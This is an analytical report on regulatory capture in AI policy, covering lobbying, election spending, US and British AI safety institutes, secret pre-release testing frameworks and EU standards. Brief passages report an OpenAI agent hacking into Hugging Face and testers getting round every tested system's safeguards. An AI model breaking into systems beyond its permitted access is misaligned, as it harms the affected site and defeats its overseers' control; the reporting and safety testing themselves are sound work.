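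Companies can also fund the researchers whom officials consult. Birhane and colleagues describe academics who draw company salaries while publishing under a university's name, company-sponsored doctorates, and researchers who depend on companies for data and computing power. They note that large technology companies sponsor FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing where they published this criticism. Sponsorship evidently does not keep critical papers out. It may have more effect on which questions researchers study, but that is much harder to observe.

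### Interviews with policy experts

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, tried to find out which channels matter most in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, including one group interview, with people from government, universities, think tanks and other organisations outside industry. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

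Experts named agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials worry about and which measures they consider, for example by persuading them to regulate the businesses that use a model instead of the company that built it. Advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. According to the abstract by Wei and colleagues, cultural capture through status came up in 7 interviews, as did influence over the media.

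These numbers count interviews, so they do not measure how often companies use a channel or how well it works. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which were most relevant, and this probably made the experts more likely to mention the ones in it. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through their own contacts.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that rules would be too weak or would never be adopted. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough to be worth protecting. Another thought that regulatory barriers could hardly matter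 when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues also had difficulty establishing a benchmark. They asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and recorded 14 goals, including innovation, legal certainty and the empowerment of communities. Almost everyone wanted to prevent harm, but experts with different priorities could disagree about whether the same law served the public.

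Some of the findings were soon out of date. No interviewee thought that companies were seeking capture at the time by changing the structure of regulation. Wei and colleagues include weak federal laws that override state laws in this category. By mid-2025, whether to override state AI laws had become one of the largest disputes in American AI policy.

### Accounts of influence in the press

Birhane and colleagues studied capture through news reports. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss articles about AI regulation, and the researchers combined their notes with earlier studies to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

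They then applied the list to 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles on regulation and capture that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first of these periods also included the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the shared collection and 170 in the Reuters reports, 11 of which contained none.

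The choice of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles in the researchers' own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. For the movement of officials into and out of companies, the figures were 24 and 5 percent. The total of 249 is therefore weak evidence of how common these practices are. Reporters also write about what is new or scandalous, so they are less likely to cover routine meetings with lobbyists.

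Two people annotated each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44, and agreed on none for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by going through the evidence together, which removes simple oversights, but another pair of annotators might have settled them differently.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fail the test that Carpenter and Moss propose. The list includes exaggerating what a technology can do and disregarding existing laws, but a company can infringe copyright without changing any rule. It also includes governments "adopting industry framing", but an official who says that regulation slows innovation may have reached that view independently.

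Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency is therefore much stronger than their data support. The list is more useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

Neither group of researchers measured how far policy moved. Yackee and Yackee came closer in their study of US labour and transport rules. A similar study of AI policy would need to follow a bill through its drafts and match each change to a request, including companies' private requests.

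### From licensing to pre-emption

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that did not meet safety standards. His proposal seemed to fit Stigler's hypothesis that politically powerful industries try to control entry.

Critics charged that OpenAI wanted to shut out its rivals. The investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were among those who warned of capture. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in this sense, to mean that established firms support strict rules in order to block new firms. They also question the sincerity of some accusations from people in the industry. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups, and Meta was releasing models that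 anyone could download, so both had something to lose from a licensing requirement.

A licence could exclude competitors by costing too much to obtain, which would hurt small firms most. OpenAI's leaders responded to this concern the same month by proposing to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from licensing. But an agency can also refuse applicants who can easily afford to comply, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines for forty years. The expert who thought billion-dollar training runs made regulatory barriers irrelevant considered only the cost. Licensing might be especially hard on developers who publish their models for download, since they cannot recall a model after an agency withdraws its licence.

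Congress never created the agency, so policy did not move and capture did not occur. At most, Altman's proposal was an attempt at it.

Two years later, in March 2025, OpenAI instead urged the federal government to relieve AI companies of burdensome state laws and to rely on voluntary cooperation. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". That month the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly opposed the ban and called for a federal transparency standard. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

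President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them. By April 2026, attempts to pre-empt these laws had repeatedly failed, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

Later proposals offered more in exchange. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In September, Senate negotiators were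 considering a stronger draft that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

The dispute was still unresolved at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a technology trade association campaigning for a single national rulebook while Congress considered a floor, usually a minimum standard that states may exceed. By then, technology companies had lost fights over pre-emption in the Senate and in Connecticut.

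These proposals differ too much to treat pre-emption in itself as a form of capture. The 2025 ban would have removed state protections without replacing them. If it had passed because of industry pressure, it would have been a good candidate for corrosive capture. The Senate draft might protect the public better than the state laws it would replace, which would make it hard to show that the draft departs from the public interest. That depends on details such as which state laws would disappear and who would enforce the federal duty.

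Pre-emption also fits Stigler's hypothesis poorly. A single set of rules should help small companies at least as much as large ones, because small companies can least afford lawyers to deal with fifty states' rules. The power to block unsafe models fits better, since an agency could use it to keep newcomers out.

### Money for lobbying and elections

Spending on AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The table gives some later figures. Those for the first half of 2026 come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The figure for Meta comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and the combined figure comes from the Project On Government Oversight's review of disclosures,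 *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September | about $7.5 million |

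In the first half of the year, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent 61 percent more than a year earlier.

Companies lobby about data centres, chip exports and government contracts as well as safety rules, and they disagree with one another, so this lobbying doesn't all push in one direction. Nvidia and Anthropic, whose spending POGO adds together, have taken opposite sides on whether the government should restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter.

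The election money was more openly divided. Much of it went through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Before the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, their executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The organisation campaigns for limits on such spending.

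OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors financed the largest network, Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First, a network set up to oppose it, says it wants tighter regulation. Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

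The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one contest in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)). The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and lost jobs.

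In November the AI super PACs lost their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed also lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million and that most of the money in competitive races backed losing candidates. The cryptocurrency industry spent well over half of the $250 million.

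The money may have had an effect despite the lost elections. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and campaign-finance records would not show that decision. But an attempt to influence policy becomes capture only if policy changes, and Congress had not given the companies what they wanted on pre-emption.

So far, the evidence mostly goes against Stigler's hypothesis about entry. One leading company proposed licensing but later argued against requiring approval before release, and the industry's largest political network has worked for lighter rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that technology companies in recent decades have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules.

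A defender of Stigler could argue that AI companies had little to protect in 2023 because they were not yet making much money. That argument is getting weaker. The Campaign Legal Center puts US AI market revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If the largest developers want protection from new competitors, they can be expected to start asking for it soon.

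### Other explanations

A company may support regulation because it believes the risks are real. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that some companies fully accepted protecting public health and safety as a priority. Another suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law so that competitors would have to match them. Both motives can operate in one company. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a rule that protects the public is not captured just because a company profits from it. If the rule is harmful, intent matters, because sincerely misjudging the public interest is not capture. In practice, sincere belief is hard to separate from self-interest, because people find it easy to believe in policies that benefit them.

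OpenAI's change of position is hard to explain by either a desire for protection from rivals or a fear of powerful models alone. By 2025 it had more rivals than in 2023, and models had become more powerful. The change of administration is a likelier explanation, since Washington had shown interest in licensing in 2023 but the White House wanted fewer rules by 2025. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Axios similarly says that AI companies can put forward their grander proposals knowing that these will probably not be adopted.

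Officials may also agree with industry on the merits. The Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws pleased many AI companies, but its members may have held that view before any company donated or lobbied. The Campaign Legal Center treats the administration's policies as a return on the industry's donations. To establish this, it would have to show that the administration would have acted differently without the money. Reiss (2014), a legal scholar, argues that the word "capture" is unhelpful, because calling a close relationship between regulators and industry "capture" condemns it before anyone has looked at its benefits. Her objection is partly right for AI, where officials cannot learn much about unreleased models without the developers' help. It applies less to the strict definition of capture, which requires evidence of harm to the public.

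Carpenter and Moss observe that unions or activists, not only companies, could capture regulation, for instance if they valued safety more highly than the public does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to protect them from competition with AI.

Groups worried about catastrophic risk have wealthy backers as well. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics of the industry also depend on donors. Birhane and colleagues list the MacArthur Foundation and a group funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar among their laboratory's supporters.

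An even-handed investigator would ask the same questions about these groups as about companies, including whether they moved policy away from a stated public interest. These groups have far fewer resources overall than industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. But the two sides overlap. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic funds a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI companies.

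## AI safety institutes and government testing by agreement

Officials need access to a new AI model to assess how dangerous it is before its release, and the American and British AI safety institutes have to negotiate with developers for that access.

### The American institute and its three names

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that does not regulate companies. According to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, the institute got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024 and a $10 million budget in March. No statute created the institute, so Congress never had to decide what it should test for or what should happen when a model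 failed.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers.

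Because no statute established the institute, it was easy to change. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just said at an awards ceremony that developers wanted somewhere to have a model checked, and that "we're not going to regulate it". CAISI also got the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

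CAISI's two jobs can conflict because officials who find a serious flaw in an American model also give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it. But a mission statement is weak evidence of how testers behave, and CAISI went on to test more companies' models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026.

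By then the organisation was poorly funded and its leadership was unstable. It still has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the centre as industry's point of contact.

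CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that administration officials ordered a pause in June while agencies carried out a new executive order. Members of Congress began asking about it in August. The pause does not cover everything the centre writes, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft CAISSI guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The guidance may help outsiders test models, but it doesn't include results for any particular model.

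The pause could help industry by sparing developers embarrassment, though some of the centre's earlier reports had suited American companies. One from 2025 rated the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek behind American ones in both capability and security. Gizmodo links the pause to a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much of the work the public should see.

### What the June 2026 order provides

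In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. Within two months, by Anthropic's count, Mythos had found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open-source software (Insurance Journal (2026)). Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register (2026)), which covers testing in Section 3.

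As a first step, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define this term further. The tests concern hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The three agencies had to consult several bodies, including NIST, the parent of the government's own AI testing centre.

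The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessors. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are secret, the public cannot comment on them as it could on an ordinary draft rule.

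The order directed the agencies to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". A company may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. If it is, the company may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which are organisations that get a model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power networks. The government's examination period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public release. The company and the government choose the partners together, and the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

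The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that officials reject as a trusted partner cannot sue under it, and neither can a citizen who thinks the tests are too easy.

Section 3 does not cover what officials should do if a test shows that a model is dangerous, which is the question that matters most to the public. Presumably, they can ask the developer to wait.

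### The cut from 90 days to 30

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and thought it could interfere with America's lead over China, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios the reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

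Semafor instead reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until March, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. Its sources thought they succeeded because some economic officials and members of the vice president's staff already wanted faster AI development. Musk denied this and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg (The Standard).

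When Trump signed the order twelve days later, the window had been cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The government therefore cut 60 of the 76 days that these companies wanted removed. The order gives no reason for the new figure.

This is the clearest case so far of US testing policy moving towards what some companies had asked for, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Nobody has shown that the public interest required 90 days. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review could be too short to find the risks, but it does not say how long would be enough. The cause is also in dispute, and Trump's own dislike of regulation may have been enough to cause the shift.

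The industry was not united either. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary vetting system, although their own models stood to be vetted. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought Sacks had delayed the order but failed to change most of it.

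### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, although the order classified the benchmarks, not the framework.

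Companies had sent back requested changes, or "red lines", on the draft framework, but nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the final text, so the companies have essentially been relying on memory. Outsiders know the text only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed, meaning that the developer does not publish it for download, and must combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. The framework leaves both of these conditions vague. It requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review, and it assigns the review to officials from several agencies. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

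One source paraphrased the government's definition of a frontier model to Axios as "you know when you're making" one. That definition may work for now, while a handful of companies lead the field and talk to officials regularly. But it would not help a newcomer, or anyone trying to prove that a company failed to submit a model it should have.

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there has been no sign of its publication since. By that date, pressure to release it had grown because an OpenAI agent had hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) found that the framework had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to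 report serious incidents to regulators.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy gives the companies involved an advantage. They can plan around terms that others have to guess at. Groups on the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the text, and Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement.

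The framework is a weak barrier to entry in Stigler's sense, though. A small AI developer can release a model without following it, whereas a trucking company in the 1960s needed a licence to haul freight between states. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework anyway, so the review falls mostly on the leaders. Early access could matter more to competition. If a developer and the government together decide which security firm or bank gets a powerful model first, they may give that firm a head start, and its rivals have no published standard on which to base an objection.

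### The British institute

Britain's institute has no stronger legal basis. The government created it from an existing task force in November 2023, without a statute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no separate legal identity. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make testing agreements legally binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

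The institute therefore has to ask developers for access, and at first it did not get much. Companies had agreed to testing before release at a summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had yet to allow it. Cooperation then improved, and in late 2024 the British and American institutes published results from joint tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release.

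Many of the institute's senior staff came from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Such backgrounds could produce cultural capture, but the job nearly requires them. The institute's budget, roughly $80 million according to the Associated Press comparison, makes it easier to hire such people.

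In July 2025 the institute's parent department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with the institute. Ministers who hope a company will invest have a reason not to antagonise it.

Despite this, the institute publishes findings about named companies. Insurance Journal mentions institute tests that showed ChatGPT was among the strongest models at tasks such as reverse engineering and cryptography. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders. The institute said the result supported a "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capabilities.

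This report is some evidence that OpenAI does not control the institute, but the evidence is limited because the institute only confirmed the rating OpenAI had already given the models. A reputation for powerful models may also help a developer with customers and investors. Better evidence comes from the institute's December 2025 review of trends, which reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, a result no developer advertises. The evidence would be stronger still if the institute publicly reported that a developer had rated a dangerous model as safe.

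The British and American institutes both depend on voluntary access and test many of the same companies' models. If developers would cooperate only in return for secrecy, the British institute could not publish as it does. The American institute's pause in publishing therefore probably has more to do with decisions in Washington than with the companies' terms for access.

### The case for industry control

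The American arrangement follows the first two steps of Lowi's pattern quite closely, although a president rather than a legislature wrote the goal. The order aims at the secure release of powerful models but sets no rule for which models count or what should follow a bad result. It then directs officials to work out the terms with the developers. Few of the statutes Lowi criticised specified so directly whom an agency should bargain with.

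It is harder to say whether the officials gave anything up in that bargaining. The developers commented on a draft of the framework, and those at the August meeting agreed to the result, according to Fortune. Yackee and Yackee could compare comments with draft and final rules, but the comments on the AI framework, its draft and its final text are all private. Officials may have excluded open models as a concession to companies that release or profit from them. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of open models, had staff in the meetings, and its chief executive had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Officials may instead have reasoned that a review before release does little good when Chinese developers publish comparable models for anyone to download.

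Lowi's third step, in which a private bargain acquires public force, has happened only in part. The federal government relies on the framework as its main procedure for examining models before release, but developers can decline to take part. Lowi's farm committees could tell a neighbour how many acres of wheat to plant, whereas AI companies have gained no such power over one another, apart from their share in choosing the trusted partners. But Ropes & Gray expects that widely adopted voluntary terms may become a standard that companies have to meet in practice, and that those who stay out may face informal pressure.

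There are early signs of the fourth step, in which the beneficiaries defend the arrangement. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. A company might do this because it wants a friendly examiner, or because it is worried about its own models and wants a competent one. The centre's tiny budget suggests that its supporters in industry have not pushed very hard or have not had much success.

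On this reading, the companies get the benefits of supervision and give up little in return. They can tell customers that the government has examined their models, under terms that the companies helped write and the public cannot see. Olney predicted much the same for the railroads under the Interstate Commerce Commission.

### The case for presidential control

Events since June are hard to fit into that account. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. In practice, however, the public lost access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created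 a De Facto Licensing System*.

Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". In July the administration allowed OpenAI to release the model generally. The Center for American Progress concludes that the President now runs a licensing system that Congress never authorised. The center is an advocacy group and a firm critic of Trump. It infers, without direct evidence, that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the sequence of events is clear, and in both cases a company lost sales it wanted.

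The theory of regulatory capture fits Anthropic especially poorly. The company had one of the first testing agreements, favoured the vetting system and commented on the draft framework, but the government still took its best models off the market. It had also been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Officials would have little use for that kind of pressure if the companies were already in charge.

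The disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 did not prevent any of this, because it says only that Section 3 creates no licensing power. Another clause preserves existing legal authority, including the power to control exports. Congress had written export-control law broadly enough for officials to use it against a chatbot. Lowi's complaint about vague statutes applies here, although in this case the broad wording strengthened the president rather than an interest group.

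CAISI, the testing centre, apparently examined Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders.

The centre has since moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November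 two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The reporting line is too new for there to be evidence for either prediction. But an informal line is harder to oversee than a formal one, because Congress and the courts have no document showing who gave an instruction.

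Mashaw defends delegation on the ground that voters can hold a president responsible for it. That defence would apply to AI testing if voters could see how the President controls it, but they cannot read the framework, the benchmarks or, since June, CAISSI's reviews.

Industry influence better explains some of the order's terms, such as the shorter window, while presidential control better explains what happened to Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The two explanations overlap because some of the people who influence Trump run AI companies or invest in them. Their influence is personal and can end with a quarrel, whereas the farm organisations kept their influence through nine presidencies. A developer that refused a government request and released its model anyway would show how voluntary the arrangement is.

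## Technical standards and codes written with industry

American and British safety tests are voluntary for AI developers. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies that violate it face fines, but it leaves much of its detail to technical standards and a code of practice, both of which AI companies help write.

### From the Act to a standard

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" for products and left the technical details to recognised standards organisations. Two of these, CEN and CENELEC, handle AI. They are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries.

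The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In May 2023, before the Act passed, the European Commission (the EU's executive) asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, such as risk management and human oversight. It issued an amended request in 2025. A joint committee, JTC 21, develops the standards. National bodies appoint experts, who write drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body, and normally to a vote of the national members.

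The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Companies may choose not to follow it, but most probably will, because they would otherwise have to show in some other way that they comply.

### What counts as acceptable risk

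Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not set an acceptable level.

JTC 21 sent its draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), out for comment in May 2026. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It therefore leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question legislators had left to the committee.

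Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its tests show that the software rejects qualified women slightly more often than equally qualified men. Under the draft, the company must have a policy for setting its criteria, test the software, reduce the risk, evaluate the remaining risk and keep records of these steps. But the draft sets no maximum acceptable gap, so two companies could choose different limits, such as one percentage point and five, and both follow the standard. Discrimination law would still apply to them, but a rejected applicant would have to discover the gap before basing a claim on it.

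The committee put its guidance on fundamental rights in an informative annex, which companies do not have to follow. It also told providers to take account of the "state of the art" when they decide whether a system is fit to sell. It defined this as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. If most companies test for bias superficially, a provider could argue that superficial testing is the state of the art.

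The draft borrows heavily from the international standard for medical devices, which also makes manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so this rule did not originate as a favour to AI companies. But an outside body must examine the more dangerous medical devices before they go on sale, while the providers of most high-risk AI systems may assess themselves, so the same wording gives AI companies more freedom than it gives makers of devices such as pacemakers.

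The Commission could still object. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that give objectively verifiable results. A standard that lets each company pick its own limit seems hard to reconcile with those requirements.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched for people who described themselves online as members of JTC 21, and found 143. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) states that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Academics and think-tank staff accounted for 16 percent and civil society for 9 percent. More than half of the company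 representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four current employees of Microsoft and four of IBM.

The European Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry was still the majority. A year later, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it instead cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

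Neither count covers every expert. Consultants and company staff may be more likely than officials to advertise their committee work online, which would inflate industry's share in the first count. The second depends on who answered the questionnaire and on what "independent" means. A self-employed consultant whose clients include a large technology company might choose that label, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultancies with industry. The Commission has no official figures to settle the matter, because the membership list it can see shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

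Even exact membership figures would be incomplete evidence of influence. National bodies cast the formal votes, but a company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Companies also bring internal policies that can serve as a first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, said that those who already have a policy can frame the discussion.

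These accounts describe opportunities to influence a standard. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, so outsiders cannot match changes between drafts to companies' requests.

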